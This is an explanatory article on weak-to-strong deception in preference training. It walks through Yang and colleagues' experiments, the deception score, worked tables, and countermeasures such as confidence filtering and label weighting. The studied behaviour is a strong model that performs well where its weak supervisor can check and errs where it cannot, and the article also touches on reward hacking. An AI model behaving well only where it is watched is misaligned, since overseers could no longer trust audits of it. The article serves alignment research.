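# Countermeasures against weak-to-strong deception in preference-based alignment

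## How a strong model can fail where its weak supervisor cannot see

Weak-to-strong deception can arise when a more capable AI model learns from the judgments of a less capable one. The trained model behaves well on cases its supervisor can judge and badly on cases the supervisor cannot. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) named the failure, measured it in language models and tried three countermeasures, with mostly disappointing results.

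Developers steer language models largely by asking human raters which of two responses is better, which works as long as the raters can tell. Raters often cannot judge a million lines of intricate code, and in such cases the human is the weak supervisor. To study this problem, researchers use a small language model in place of the human and a larger one in place of a model too capable for humans to check.

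### Learning from preferences

Each preference pair in these experiments consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. In one pair from Yang and colleagues' data, a user asks for ways to steal electricity from a utility company. One response lists five methods, while the other covers assistance programmes, energy efficiency and the consequences of theft. If the goal is harmlessness, the second response is the right choice. This human-annotated preference is the ground truth against which researchers score every model.

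The older way of using such pairs goes through a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how it works. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A is better than B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

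Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5, a lead of 1.1 gives 0.75 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the network to minimize −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response), which makes the labelled preferences as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point.

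Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. For any reward function, the language model that best balances reward against drift from the starting model has a known mathematical form. Rearranging that form gives the reward as β × log(the model's probability for the response ÷ the starting model's probability for it), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The constant β sets how strongly training resists drift. Both responses share the prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the loss applies directly to the language model. This method is called direct preference optimization, or DPO. Each update makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with bigger steps on the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly.

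*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) simplifies DPO by dropping the starting model from the formula. The reward becomes the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the loss includes a margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Ranking responses by reward is then the same as ranking them by likelihood when the model generates text. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) points out that these two rankings often differ under DPO.

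For any of these methods, one can compute a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a model favours the truly better response. A confidence below 0.5 means the model prefers the worse response. For a reward model, the confidence is the sigmoid (σ) of the better response's score minus the worse one's. For SimPO, Yang and colleagues apply σ to the difference in average log-probability per token, so a confidence of 0.75 means that the better response's tokens are, on geometric average, three times as probable as the worse one's.

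### When the labels come from a weaker model

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) set up the experiment that most later work builds on. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on ground truth and used it to label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a larger model, the strong model, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on ground truth, which gives a ceiling on its performance.

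Naively, the strong model should end up as a copy of its supervisor, errors included, since copying is what this training rewards. Burns and colleagues had a reason to hope for more. A large model has already picked up many of the relevant concepts from its pretraining text, so the weak labels may only need to point to the right one. They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model on ground truth − weak supervisor)

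Each term is an accuracy on the same test set. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the strong model trained on weak labels scores 65%, then PGR = (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well with weak labels as with ground truth.

On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the performance gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2. When the task was to predict which ChatGPT response people preferred, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was only about 10% and almost never passed 20%. When the strong model was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on this task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

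Those numbers are from 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two people spent seven days tuning four known methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. Nine AI agents then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that one of the agents' methods gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a large production model.

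Performance gap recovered (PGR) also becomes unreliable when the weak supervisor performs nearly as well as the strong ceiling, because its denominator, the gap between the two, approaches zero. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports values of 1537.5% and −1315.4%. The strong model that scored 1537.5% transferred badly to a second harmlessness dataset.

A bigger limitation here is that PGR is calculated from averages. Two strong models that both score 70% can have the same PGR even if one makes errors that its supervisor would catch and the other makes errors that its supervisor would accept.

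### Four areas of knowledge

Yang and colleagues therefore sort the test cases by whether the strong model and the weak supervisor know them, which gives four areas. A case counts as known to a model if the model, after training on ground truth, judges it correctly with a confidence of at least 0.75. All other cases count as unknown, including those the model judges correctly with a confidence of 0.6.

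When training also rewards a goal that conflicts with harmlessness, such as helpfulness, the strong model gets some cases wrong that it would otherwise get right. Yang and colleagues call these losses the conflict tax and argue that it should fall on the four areas in a particular order.

| Expected order | Strong model | Weak supervisor | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not know | Does not know | Neither model has a firm judgment to lose |
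| 2 | Does not know | Knows | The strong model's judgment is easy to shift, and the supervisor can notice |
| 3 | Knows | Knows | The loss is real, but the supervisor can notice it |
| 4 | Knows | Does not know | The strong model had the right answer, and the supervisor cannot notice the loss |

The order is based on intuition about how a well-behaved system would degrade, and nobody has derived it from a theory of training. Still, there is good reason to put the strong-known, weak-unknown area last. If the strong model only did well where its supervisor already did, there would be little reason to use weak-to-strong training. The supervisor also cannot check the strong model's behaviour in this area. An audit on cases the supervisor can check will show good behaviour, but it would be wrong to conclude that the strong model behaves the same way elsewhere.

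The electricity pair belongs in the bottom row. After training on ground truth, the weak supervisor, GPT-2, had a confidence of 0.43 on it, and the strong model, Mistral-7B, had 0.99. When Mistral-7B learned from GPT-2's labels alone, its confidence was 0.53, which still counts as correct. Adding helpfulness data lowered it to 0.30, so the model now favoured the list of methods. Most of the total drop, from 0.99 to 0.53, came from training on the weak labels.

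### How often it happens

Yang and colleagues measure the failure with a deception score, the share of the conflict tax that falls in the strong-known, weak-unknown area. They began with reward models built from the GPT-2 family and two larger OPT models, using 4,000 harmlessness pairs for each stage of training and 4,000 for testing. They created the conflict either by adding helpfulness data (implicit conflict) or by directly rewarding the strong model whenever it made a harmful judgment (explicit conflict).

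All the scores were around or above 0.2. Some passed 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. The score rose as the strong model became more capable and fell as the supervisor improved, with the other model held fixed in each case.

The pattern also appeared under SimPO and DPO, where the strong model received only the supervisor's verdicts. In reward modelling, the strong model trains on the supervisor's probabilities, which show where the supervisor is unsure and could have explained the pattern. The pattern also held with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, and with the threshold for "known" set anywhere between 0.70 and 0.85.

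Part of the rise in the deception score with capability is expected by chance. A stronger model knows more, so the strong-known, weak-unknown area grows and more of the errors fall in it. Yang and colleagues checked this with the largest GPT-2 as supervisor and found that the deception score grew faster than the area did, particularly under explicit conflict. They infer that stronger models are more prone to fail in exactly that area. This is plausible, but it rests on single runs because the team lacked the resources to repeat the experiments. The direction of the trend across many pairs of models is more trustworthy than any one score. Under SimPO, strong models supervised by the two smallest GPT-2s did not even match their supervisors' accuracy, so in these cases there was little weak-to-strong success for a conflict to reduce.

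Yang and colleagues also compared training on weak labels with training on ground truth when no second goal was present, and found the failure there too, at lower rates. But weak labels are wrong more often where the weak supervisor is unsure, and a strong model that faithfully learned those wrong labels would produce the same result. The researchers concede that they cannot distinguish this from deception, so their main tests add a conflicting goal and use the model trained without one as the reference.

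### What "deception" means here

The word "deception" suggests more than these experiments measure. Yang and colleagues ask whether strong models might "deliberately make mistakes", and they conjecture that a strong model can sense where its supervisor's knowledge ends, but they count errors, sorted by who could have caught them. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) also defines deception by behaviour. Its measure of "blind-spot deception" is the share of a strong model's errors that it makes confidently while the weak supervisor is near 50:50.

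Showing that a model deceives on purpose takes stronger evidence. According to Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, one would have to show that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its outputs on that basis. A drop in confidence from 0.53 to 0.30 shows none of these. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates how little an output can prove with a program in which one coin toss determines whether it trades on inside information and another determines whether it admits doing so. Nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone, but a quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade.

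In these tests, the strong model ranks two responses, and the researchers compare its ranking with ground truth. This is not lying in the everyday sense, because lying means asserting something you believe is false and intending the listener to accept it, and the model asserts nothing to its supervisor.

Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in whatever scores it, is more closely related to weak-to-strong deception. In both, the model does well on what the supervisor can judge and badly on what it cannot. Yang and colleagues see two differences. First, studies of reward hacking usually compare two qualities of a response, such as style and instruction-following, while weak-to-strong deception concerns two areas of knowledge within one quality, such as harmlessness. Second, reward hacking studies tend to involve a single reward signal, while Yang and colleagues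 combine several and examine how adding one changes the model's behaviour on another.

### Where one could intervene

If the weak preference labels cause the problem, the simplest remedy is to discard the supervisor's low-confidence labels or give them less weight. A more ambitious option is to improve the supervisor. A model of intermediate ability could be trained by the weak model and then supervise the strong one, which should leave fewer cases where the strong model has knowledge its supervisor lacks.

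Another approach keeps the labels but changes how the strong model uses them. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that reinforces the strong model's own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. On language tasks with the widest gap between the models, median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The strong model also agreed with its supervisor less often, mainly because it copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But these experiments included no conflicting goal, so they provide evidence about accuracy, not about whether the added term would lower a deception score.

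Lie detectors use the strong model's internal activations. If the model represents one answer as true but outputs another, a probe of those activations might reveal the mismatch to the preference labeller, even when the labeller could not have judged the answer unaided.

One can also address the conflicting goal itself. In an example from *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), a user asks for a senator's home address. A response that supplies an address scores 9.63 for helpfulness and −30.25 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores −0.46 and 15.13. Better labels will not remove the conflict between the two goals for that pair, and *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) finds that training one reward model on both goals creates a tension inside it. The goals conflict less in other pairs. When a user asked for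 help with a phishing website, a refusal that offered legitimate guidance scored 16.87 points higher on helpfulness than a bare refusal and 6.19 points lower on harmlessness.

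## The implicit conflict test, step by step

A test can show whether a countermeasure works only if the failure occurs without it. Yang and colleagues' test relies on the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. The strong model learns harmlessness from a weak supervisor and helpfulness from reliable data, and the researchers then check which harmlessness judgments it has lost.

### Data, models and training

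The harmlessness pairs come from CAI-Harmless, a dataset whose prompts are single messages. Yang and colleagues split it randomly into three sets of 4,000 pairs and proceeded as follows.

1. They trained the weak supervisor on the first set, using ground truth labels. They also trained a copy of the strong model on this set, to find out what the strong model is able to know.
2. The weak supervisor labelled the second set.
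3. They trained a fresh copy of the strong model on those weak preference labels alone. This copy is the reference.
4. They trained another fresh copy on the same weak labels together with 4,000 helpfulness pairs. These pairs came with ground truth labels from HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human preferences.
5. They ran all four models on the third set and compared the results.

Yang and colleagues treat the labels in CAI-Harmless as human preferences. But *Constitutional AI*, which they cite as the dataset's source, describes using a model to compare responses for harmlessness, which greatly reduces the need for human labels. Some of the ground-truth labels may therefore come from another model. This has little effect on comparisons among the four models, because the labels are the same for all of them, but a "wrong" judgment here strictly means one that disagrees with the dataset.

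The main SimPO experiments used seven models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of OPT (2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B. Seven models make 21 pairings of a weaker model with a stronger one, and each pairing needs its own runs with and without the conflict.

Before SimPO begins, each model trains for one epoch on the chosen responses. This brings its output closer to the text in the preference pairs. In weak-to-strong training, the chosen responses are the ones the weak supervisor picked, including its mistakes. When the supervisor picks the worse response, the strong model therefore learns first to write it and then to prefer it.

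### Three training objectives

SimPO gives each pair a loss, which training tries to reduce. With the settings Yang and colleagues chose, the loss for a label that favours response A over response B is

L(A over B) = −log σ(2 × (average log-probability of A − average log-probability of B) − 1)

The averages are per token. The 2 is a scaling constant, β, and the 1 is the margin, γ, both within the ranges that worked well in *SimPO*. If the tokens of A and B are equally probable on average, the loss is 1.31. It falls to 0.26 when A's tokens are three times as probable as B's, and it rises to 2.76 when B's are 2.3 times as probable as A's.

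Without a conflict, the strong model minimizes this loss on the weak labels and nothing else:

**No conflict** = average of L(supervisor's choice over the other response), across the harmlessness pairs

For implicit conflict, Yang and colleagues add a second average of the same form:

**Implicit conflict** = average of L(supervisor's choice over the other response), across the harmlessness pairs
\+ average of L(annotators' choice over the other response), across the helpfulness pairs

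The harmlessness term rewards agreement with the weak supervisor, even when the supervisor is wrong. The helpfulness term rewards agreement with human annotators on a different set of prompts. The two terms have equal weight, and the formula has no coefficient for adjusting the strength of the conflict.

The helpfulness term contains no harmlessness pairs, so it never directly rewards a harmful judgment. The two terms conflict because they adjust the same weights. An update that makes detailed, compliant answers more likely for a question about cooking can also make them more likely for a question about theft.

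The helpfulness labels are ground truth, but the harmlessness labels contain the weak supervisor's errors, and a model may well sacrifice harmlessness because its labels are noisier. Yang and colleagues left for future work the case in which one weak supervisor provides both sets of labels, which is arguably closer to how humans would supervise a model more capable than themselves.

The model with the conflicting goal is also trained on more pairs, 8,000 compared with 4,000 for the reference. Yang and colleagues report no control run with 4,000 extra pairs that do not conflict with harmlessness, so the conflict tax includes any losses that the extra training alone would have caused.

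Explicit conflict works on the harmlessness pairs themselves:

**Explicit conflict** = average, across the harmlessness pairs, of
L(supervisor's choice over the other response)
\+ α × L(worse response over better response), only if the model currently ranks the pair wrongly

"Worse" and "better" refer to ground truth here. The main experiments use an α of 0.5, and a smaller α gave lower deception scores. Yang and colleagues describe this setup as having a second supervisor who prefers harmful responses.

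If the strong model ranks a pair wrongly and the weak label is right, the two terms pull in opposite directions, and the added term weakens the correction by up to half. If the weak label is wrong, both terms pull towards the harmful response, and the pull is exactly 1.5 times as strong as it would be without the conflict.

The weak supervisor mislabels a pair only when its confidence is below 0.5, and such pairs are by definition unknown to it. Explicit conflict therefore strengthens the push towards harmful judgments only where the supervisor lacks knowledge. This alone could cause some concentration of errors in the weak-unknown area, even if the strong model cannot detect what its supervisor knows.

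### Why the countermeasures faced implicit conflict

Yang and colleagues tested their countermeasures under implicit conflict, partly because it is closer to practice. Developers collect preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025), for example, describes a dataset of 166,800 preference annotations, some of which judge the two separately. The explicit penalty is more artificial because applying it requires knowing which response is truly better on the same pairs that the weak supervisor is there to label.

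Explicit conflict would also have made one countermeasure, filtering the training data, look good almost automatically. Suppose the filter keeps only the pairs that the weak supervisor judges correctly with a confidence of at least 0.75. Most of these pairs will be easy for the strong model too, so it will rarely misjudge them. Since the penalty applies only to misjudged pairs, it would almost never apply, and the conflict would be gone from training. A low deception score would then be little evidence of how a model behaves when it still has a competing goal to satisfy. Under implicit conflict, the helpfulness pairs still train the model toward a competing goal, however clean the harmlessness labels are.

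### From four confidences to one score

Each test case yields four confidences, one from each model. Under SimPO, each confidence is σ(average log-probability of the better response − average log-probability of the worse response), without the β and the margin that appear in the loss. Leaving out β affects which cases count as known, because multiplying the difference by β = 2 would turn a confidence of 0.75 into 0.90.

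Osooli and colleagues use the same formula and a similar three-way split of the data, but they train with no conflicting goal. Their measure of blind-spot deception therefore counts errors the strong model makes without one, while the deception score counts only errors that appear when one is added to training.

DPO needs a different formula because it compares the summed log-probabilities of whole responses. Yang and colleagues divide each sum by 50 to bring the confidences into a usable range, and they acknowledge that this introduces a length-related bias. Their formula also leaves out the starting model, which is part of DPO's reward. *SimPO* reports that after DPO training, the ranking by reward matched the ranking by average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. The DPO scores are therefore a less direct measure of what the model learned than the SimPO scores are.

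The two models trained on ground truth determine which area a case belongs to, with 0.75 as the threshold for "known". Yang and colleagues use the ground-truth version of the strong model for this step so that both models have the same kind of training. The two strong models trained on weak labels then determine whether the case is part of the conflict tax, based only on whether each model's output is above or below 0.5.

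The pair about stealing electricity is unknown to GPT-2 but known to Mistral-7B, which had a confidence of 0.99 after training on ground truth. The paper's table labels the 0.99 "Strong-Unknown", but this must be a mistake, since 0.99 is far above the threshold and the accompanying text places the case in the strong-known area.

Dividing a confidence by one minus itself gives the ratio of the two responses' per-token probabilities, which makes the changes easier to picture. After training on ground truth, the tokens of the safe response were on average 99 times as probable as those of the harmful one. After training on weak labels alone, the ratio was 1.13, so the model was close to indifferent, and adding the helpfulness data lowered it to 0.43. The pair is therefore part of the conflict tax, and it counts in both the top and the bottom of the deception score:

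deception score = (conflict tax cases in the strong-known, weak-unknown area) / (all conflict tax cases)

The table below works through a small example. Case 1 has the real values from the electricity pair, and the other nine are invented.

| Case | Weak supervisor | Strong model, ground truth | Strong model, weak labels | Strong model, weak labels and helpfulness | Known to | Part of the conflict tax? |
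|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.30 | Strong only | Yes |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.44 | Strong only | Yes |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.35 | Strong only | No, already wrong |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.62 | Strong only | No, still right |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.48 | Both | Yes |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.81 | Both | No, still right |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | Both | No, still right |
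| 8 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.46 | Weak only | Yes |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.41 | Neither | Yes |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Neither | No, newly right |

Five cases (1, 2, 5, 8 and 9) make up the conflict tax. Two of them, cases 1 and 2, are known only to the strong model, so the deception score is 2 / 5 = 0.4.

Several other cases show what the score leaves out. In case 3, the strong model errs on something that it can know but its supervisor cannot. The score still excludes this case because training on the weak labels was enough to cause the error. It also excludes case 4, although the conflict lowered the model's confidence from 0.83 to 0.62. Case 10 went from wrong to right, but the score does not subtract such gains from the losses. Accuracy includes both, and it falls from eight out of ten to four out of ten.

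A score of 0.4 also means little until one knows how large the area is. Four of the ten cases are known only to the strong model, so losses that struck at random would give a score of about 0.4 as well. For three strong models supervised by GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2, Yang and colleagues report both the score and the size of the area:

| Strong model | Share of test cases in the area | Deception score, implicit conflict | Deception score, explicit conflict |
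|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

All the scores exceed the size of the area, so the losses fall there more often than they would by chance. Under explicit conflict, the score rises from 1.3 times the area for OPT-2.7B to 3.4 times for Mistral-7B. Under implicit conflict, it is about 2.3 times the area for all three models.

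This weakens Yang and colleagues' inference that stronger models are more prone to fail in this area. Under implicit conflict, the score increases by more than the area does (0.21 against 0.09), but not by a larger proportion. In the setting where they tested the countermeasures, these three results fit a simpler account, in which the tendency to fail stays constant and a stronger model has more cases in the area. Three single runs cannot settle the matter, but they give little reason to think that the tendency grows with capability under implicit conflict.

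### Larger models and a second goal

Yang and colleagues repeated the SimPO test with Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and with Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. They did not have the resources to retrain all the weights of the largest model, so they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a fair comparison, they used it on the 8-billion-parameter models too. From comparing these two smaller models, which differ in ability, they conclude that the score depends on a model's capability and not only on its size.

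Yang and colleagues also tried the test with honesty as the main goal, using questions that have no answer as prompts. An honest model should decline to answer them, but training for helpfulness encourages a model to answer anyway. GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses and Llama-2-13B-Chat wrote the others. Using only GPT-2 models, they again found losses in the strong-known, weak-unknown area.

This experiment was much smaller than the main one. It had 400 pairs for ground truth training, 400 for weak labels and 400 for testing. The conflicting data consisted of 2,000 helpfulness pairs, so it outnumbered the weak labels five to one instead of matching them. Different models wrote the two sides of each pair, so a model could also have done well by recognizing GPT-4's style without learning anything about honesty. If the conflict caused the strong model to get 20 of the 400 test cases wrong,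 moving one of those cases into or out of the area would change the deception score by 0.05.

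## Filtering out or down-weighting doubtful labels

Yang and colleagues argue for removing doubtful labels because they hypothesize that a strong model might use wrong labels to find its supervisor's weak areas. Under SimPO, the strong model receives the supervisor's verdicts but not its confidence in them. The strong model has some judgment of its own from pretraining, however, so it may disagree with a verdict. In their example, the strong model learns during training that its supervisor cannot judge a question about amphetamine, then misbehaves on a similar question about methamphetamine.

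### The high-confidence filter

The filter drops every harmlessness pair on which the weak supervisor's confidence in the truly better response is below 0.75. It keeps a pair at 0.90 but drops one at 0.60, which the supervisor labels correctly but with low confidence, and one at 0.05, which it labels wrongly with high confidence. All the remaining labels are correct and come from the supervisor's "known" cases, which are defined by the same 0.75 threshold. The number of remaining pairs varies with the supervisor, so Yang and colleagues cut the helpfulness data to match each time.

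No real overseer could run this filter, because it needs the ground truth. People can discard judgments they were unsure about, but they cannot identify the ones they were confident in but got wrong, so a practical filter would keep the pair at 0.05. If such a filter failed, that would prove little, because the errors it missed could explain the failure. Yang and colleagues' filter misses no errors, so its failure is stronger evidence.

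Yang and colleagues compared deception scores with and without the filter across their pairs of models, under implicit conflict, and concluded that the filter does not effectively reduce deception. Each score comes from a single run, and the filtered runs use less data of both kinds, with no control run on an equally small random sample. The comparison could therefore miss a modest benefit, but the hypothesis predicts a larger one because the filter removes every wrong label.

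The result also counts against the explanation in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which describes weak-to-strong deception as a strong model overfitting to its supervisor's noisy labels. The failure persists even though this filter leaves no noisy labels to overfit.

### Why clean labels may not be enough

Yang and colleagues suggest that the strong model may infer its supervisor's strengths from the mix of examples. A filtered dataset has many pairs on topics the supervisor judges well and few on others, so the gaps could reveal where the supervisor is weak.

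This is possible but would be difficult for the strong model. It is trained on 32 pairs at a time, in one pass, and never processes the dataset as a whole. It would have to detect which topics are rare, treat their rarity as a sign of the supervisor's ignorance, and behave worse on those topics. Yang and colleagues did not test any of these steps.

A simpler explanation is that the filter removes all harmlessness training from the supervisor's weak areas, while the helpfulness pairs still train the model to prefer detailed, compliant answers. For example, the pair about stealing electricity was unknown to GPT-2, so the filter would remove pairs like it from GPT-2's training labels. The strong model would then learn harmlessness only from other topics, and the compliance it learned from the helpfulness data could carry over to electricity theft. This is an inference from the design of the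 test, and nobody has checked it experimentally.

The same reasoning would explain why the failure appears without the filter. Suppose the supervisor labels 95 of 100 pairs about violence correctly, but only 55 of 100 pairs about theft. For violence, 95 labels favour the safe response and 5 favour the harmful one, a margin of 90. For theft, the margin is only 10. Filtering out the theft pairs doesn't help, because it reduces that margin to 0. The strong model's losses could fall mostly on theft even if it had no information about its supervisor.

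Safety training can also erode when no weak supervisor is involved. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on benign data can degrade safety behaviour a model has already learned. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a gap much like the one the filter creates, in which a harmful prompt drops out of refusal training when the data pipeline fails to produce an acceptable refusal for it. The proposed remedies keep the prompt, either by retrying with stronger steering towards refusal or by attaching a generic refusal written for another prompt. An overseer could do something similar with doubtful preference pairs, but only after recognizing that the request is harmful, which a weak supervisor may be unable to do.

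Osooli and colleagues add some evidence that the location of the supervisor's uncertainty matters. They trained strong models by reinforcement learning from AI feedback and varied how they had trained the weak supervisor. On PKU-SafeRLHF, blind-spot deception was 0.457 with a supervisor trained with reinforcement learning and 0.019 with one trained only to imitate preferred responses. On HH-RLHF the order reversed, with 0.073 for the first supervisor and 0.162 for the second. Both explanations are compatible with these numbers, which come from only a few settings and involve no conflicting goal. They list uncertainty-aware data selection among the remedies to test in future work.

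An experiment could separate the two explanations by filling the gaps in the filtered data in two different ways:

- **Restore the topics only.** Replace each discarded pair with a harmless question on the same topic, such as how an electricity meter works, and two answers that differ only in fluency. Each topic regains its share of the data, but the new pairs provide no training against harmful answers.
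- **Restore the harmlessness training too.** Put the discarded pairs back with ground truth labels.

If the strong model infers its supervisor's weaknesses from the mix of topics, the deception score should fall in both versions. If the cause is a lack of harmlessness training, the score should fall only in the version that restores the discarded pairs.

### What a filter throws away

Shi and colleagues measured how much a confidence filter changes the training data. In their mathematics experiments, the chat version of a small model supervised a much larger model from the same family, either Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) or DeepSeek (7 and 67 billion). The small model answered each question ten times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the most common answer, so the filter needs no ground truth.

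Raising the threshold left a larger share of correct labels, but the remaining questions were easier and less varied. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and counting and probability questions fell from 10.79% of the data to 4.31%. Harmlessness data could lose whole topics in the same way, although nobody has published a breakdown by topic for Yang and colleagues' filter.

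To repair the damage, Shi and colleagues added a second stage:

1. Train the strong model on the questions that pass the filter.
2. Have this trained model answer the discarded questions several times each, and keep the questions on which its answers are consistent.
3. Combine both sets and train a fresh copy of the strong model on them.

The table gives the performance gap recovered (PGR) on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. A value above 100% means the strong model did better than it did with ground truth labels.

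| Models and benchmark | No filter | Best filter | Strictest filter | Best two-stage result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 7% | 99% | 60% | 121% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 36% | 113% | −13% | 121% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 51% | 83% | 70% | 90% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 66% | 120% | 7% | 127% |

Moderate filtering helped a great deal, but extreme filtering undid much or all of the gain. Keeping only the labels on which Llama 3's supervisor gave the same answer all ten times left the strong model less accurate on MATH than the supervisor. The best threshold varied widely (on MATH, 70% agreement for Llama 3 and 30% for DeepSeek), and an overseer without ground truth would have no obvious way to find it.

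The second stage added less than the PGR values suggest. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, only 5.6 percentage points of accuracy separate the supervisor from the ceiling, so a gain of 1.2 points raises PGR by 22 points. On MATH, the same model gained four correct answers out of 500. The best results are also the highest among several threshold settings, which biases them upward. Still, DeepSeek's improvement held up on a test of 5,000 questions, where PGR rose from 99% to 111%. The gains were smaller on SciQ, a set of science questions. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen as the strong model, PGR rose from 50% without a filter to 58% after the first stage and 61% after the second.

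These results are not direct evidence about deception, because PGR measures average accuracy and the models had no second goal that conflicted with correct mathematics. If they had such a goal, the second stage could be risky, because it relies on the strong model's own judgment where the supervisor is unsure. A model that consistently preferred harmful answers in those cases would pass the consistency check.

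Newer filters are better at finding correct labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict from the weak supervisor's internal activations whether its answer is right. The network learns on a dataset with known answers, then scores labels on a different dataset in the same format. On general-knowledge questions, 98% of the labels it kept were correct. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the filtered labels reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 86.0% when trained on randomly chosen weak labels and 87.0% when trained on ground truth. Across eight combinations of models, training on filtered labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on ground truth in five, better in one and worse in two.

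Such a filter produces labels close to the perfect ones that Yang and colleagues obtained by using the ground truth. Perfect labels did not solve their problem, so there is little reason to expect nearly perfect ones to. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also report that their filter favours easier examples, which could leave the same kind of gap. They tested it on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, with no preference data and no conflicting goal.

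### Weighting labels instead of removing them

A gentler option keeps every pair and reduces the influence of the doubtful ones. In Yang and colleagues' adaptive loss, each pair's harmlessness loss is multiplied by

weight = |2M − 1|

where M is the weak supervisor's confidence. A confidence of 0.55 gives a weight of 0.10, and a confidence of 0.9 gives 0.80. Because of the absolute value, a confidence of 0.1 also gives 0.80. An overseer can therefore compute the weight without knowing which response is better, but a confident mistake counts as much as a confident correct answer.

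Down-weighting pairs on which the supervisor is unsure should help in reward modelling, where the gradient from each pair is proportional to the difference between the two models' confidences. If the strong model's confidence is 0.95 and the supervisor's is 0.55, the ordinary loss pulls the strong model towards 0.55 with a gradient of magnitude 0.40. The weight reduces this to 0.04, so an unsure supervisor does less to change a correct judgment.

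But Yang and colleagues found that the adaptive loss had only a limited effect on the deception score. They tested it only in reward modelling, reasoning that a strong model would not normally receive its supervisor's probabilities in preference optimization. The experiment is a poor test of whether the strong model exploits cues about its supervisor, because the loss gives it those probabilities, which are themselves a cue.

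The weights may also strengthen the conflicting goal, helpfulness, because they are at most 1 and the published formula does not scale them back up. If the average weight were 0.4 and the helpfulness data kept its full weight, helpfulness would count 2.5 times as much as harmlessness. The doubtful pairs would contribute least, so the supervisor's weak areas would again have little harmlessness training to oppose the helpfulness data.

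Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use essentially the same weight in preference optimization. They train a small model as a reward model on 30% of the human-labelled pairs and have it label the other 70%. They then train the strong model on those labels with DPO or a related method, multiplying each pair's loss by the weight. The strong model never receives the probabilities as targets, so Yang and colleagues' reason for staying with reward modelling need not prevent a test of the deception score under DPO or SimPO, though nobody has reported one.

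Afzali and colleagues measure success by how often a separate reward model prefers the trained model's response to the response of the same model before preference training. The following results are for plain DPO with all weak labels, DPO with only the most confident 30%, and weighted DPO:

| Weak and strong model | Training data | All weak labels | Top 30% only | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
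| OPT, 125M and 1.3B | Harmlessness | 67.4% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| OPT, 125M and 1.3B | Helpfulness | 66.8% | 70.1% | 72.7% |
| OPT, 125M and 1.3B | Both | 65.9% | 67.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 7B | Harmlessness | 66.9% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 7B | Helpfulness | 52.3% | 58.7% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 7B | Both | 63.2% | 71.3% | 75.2% |

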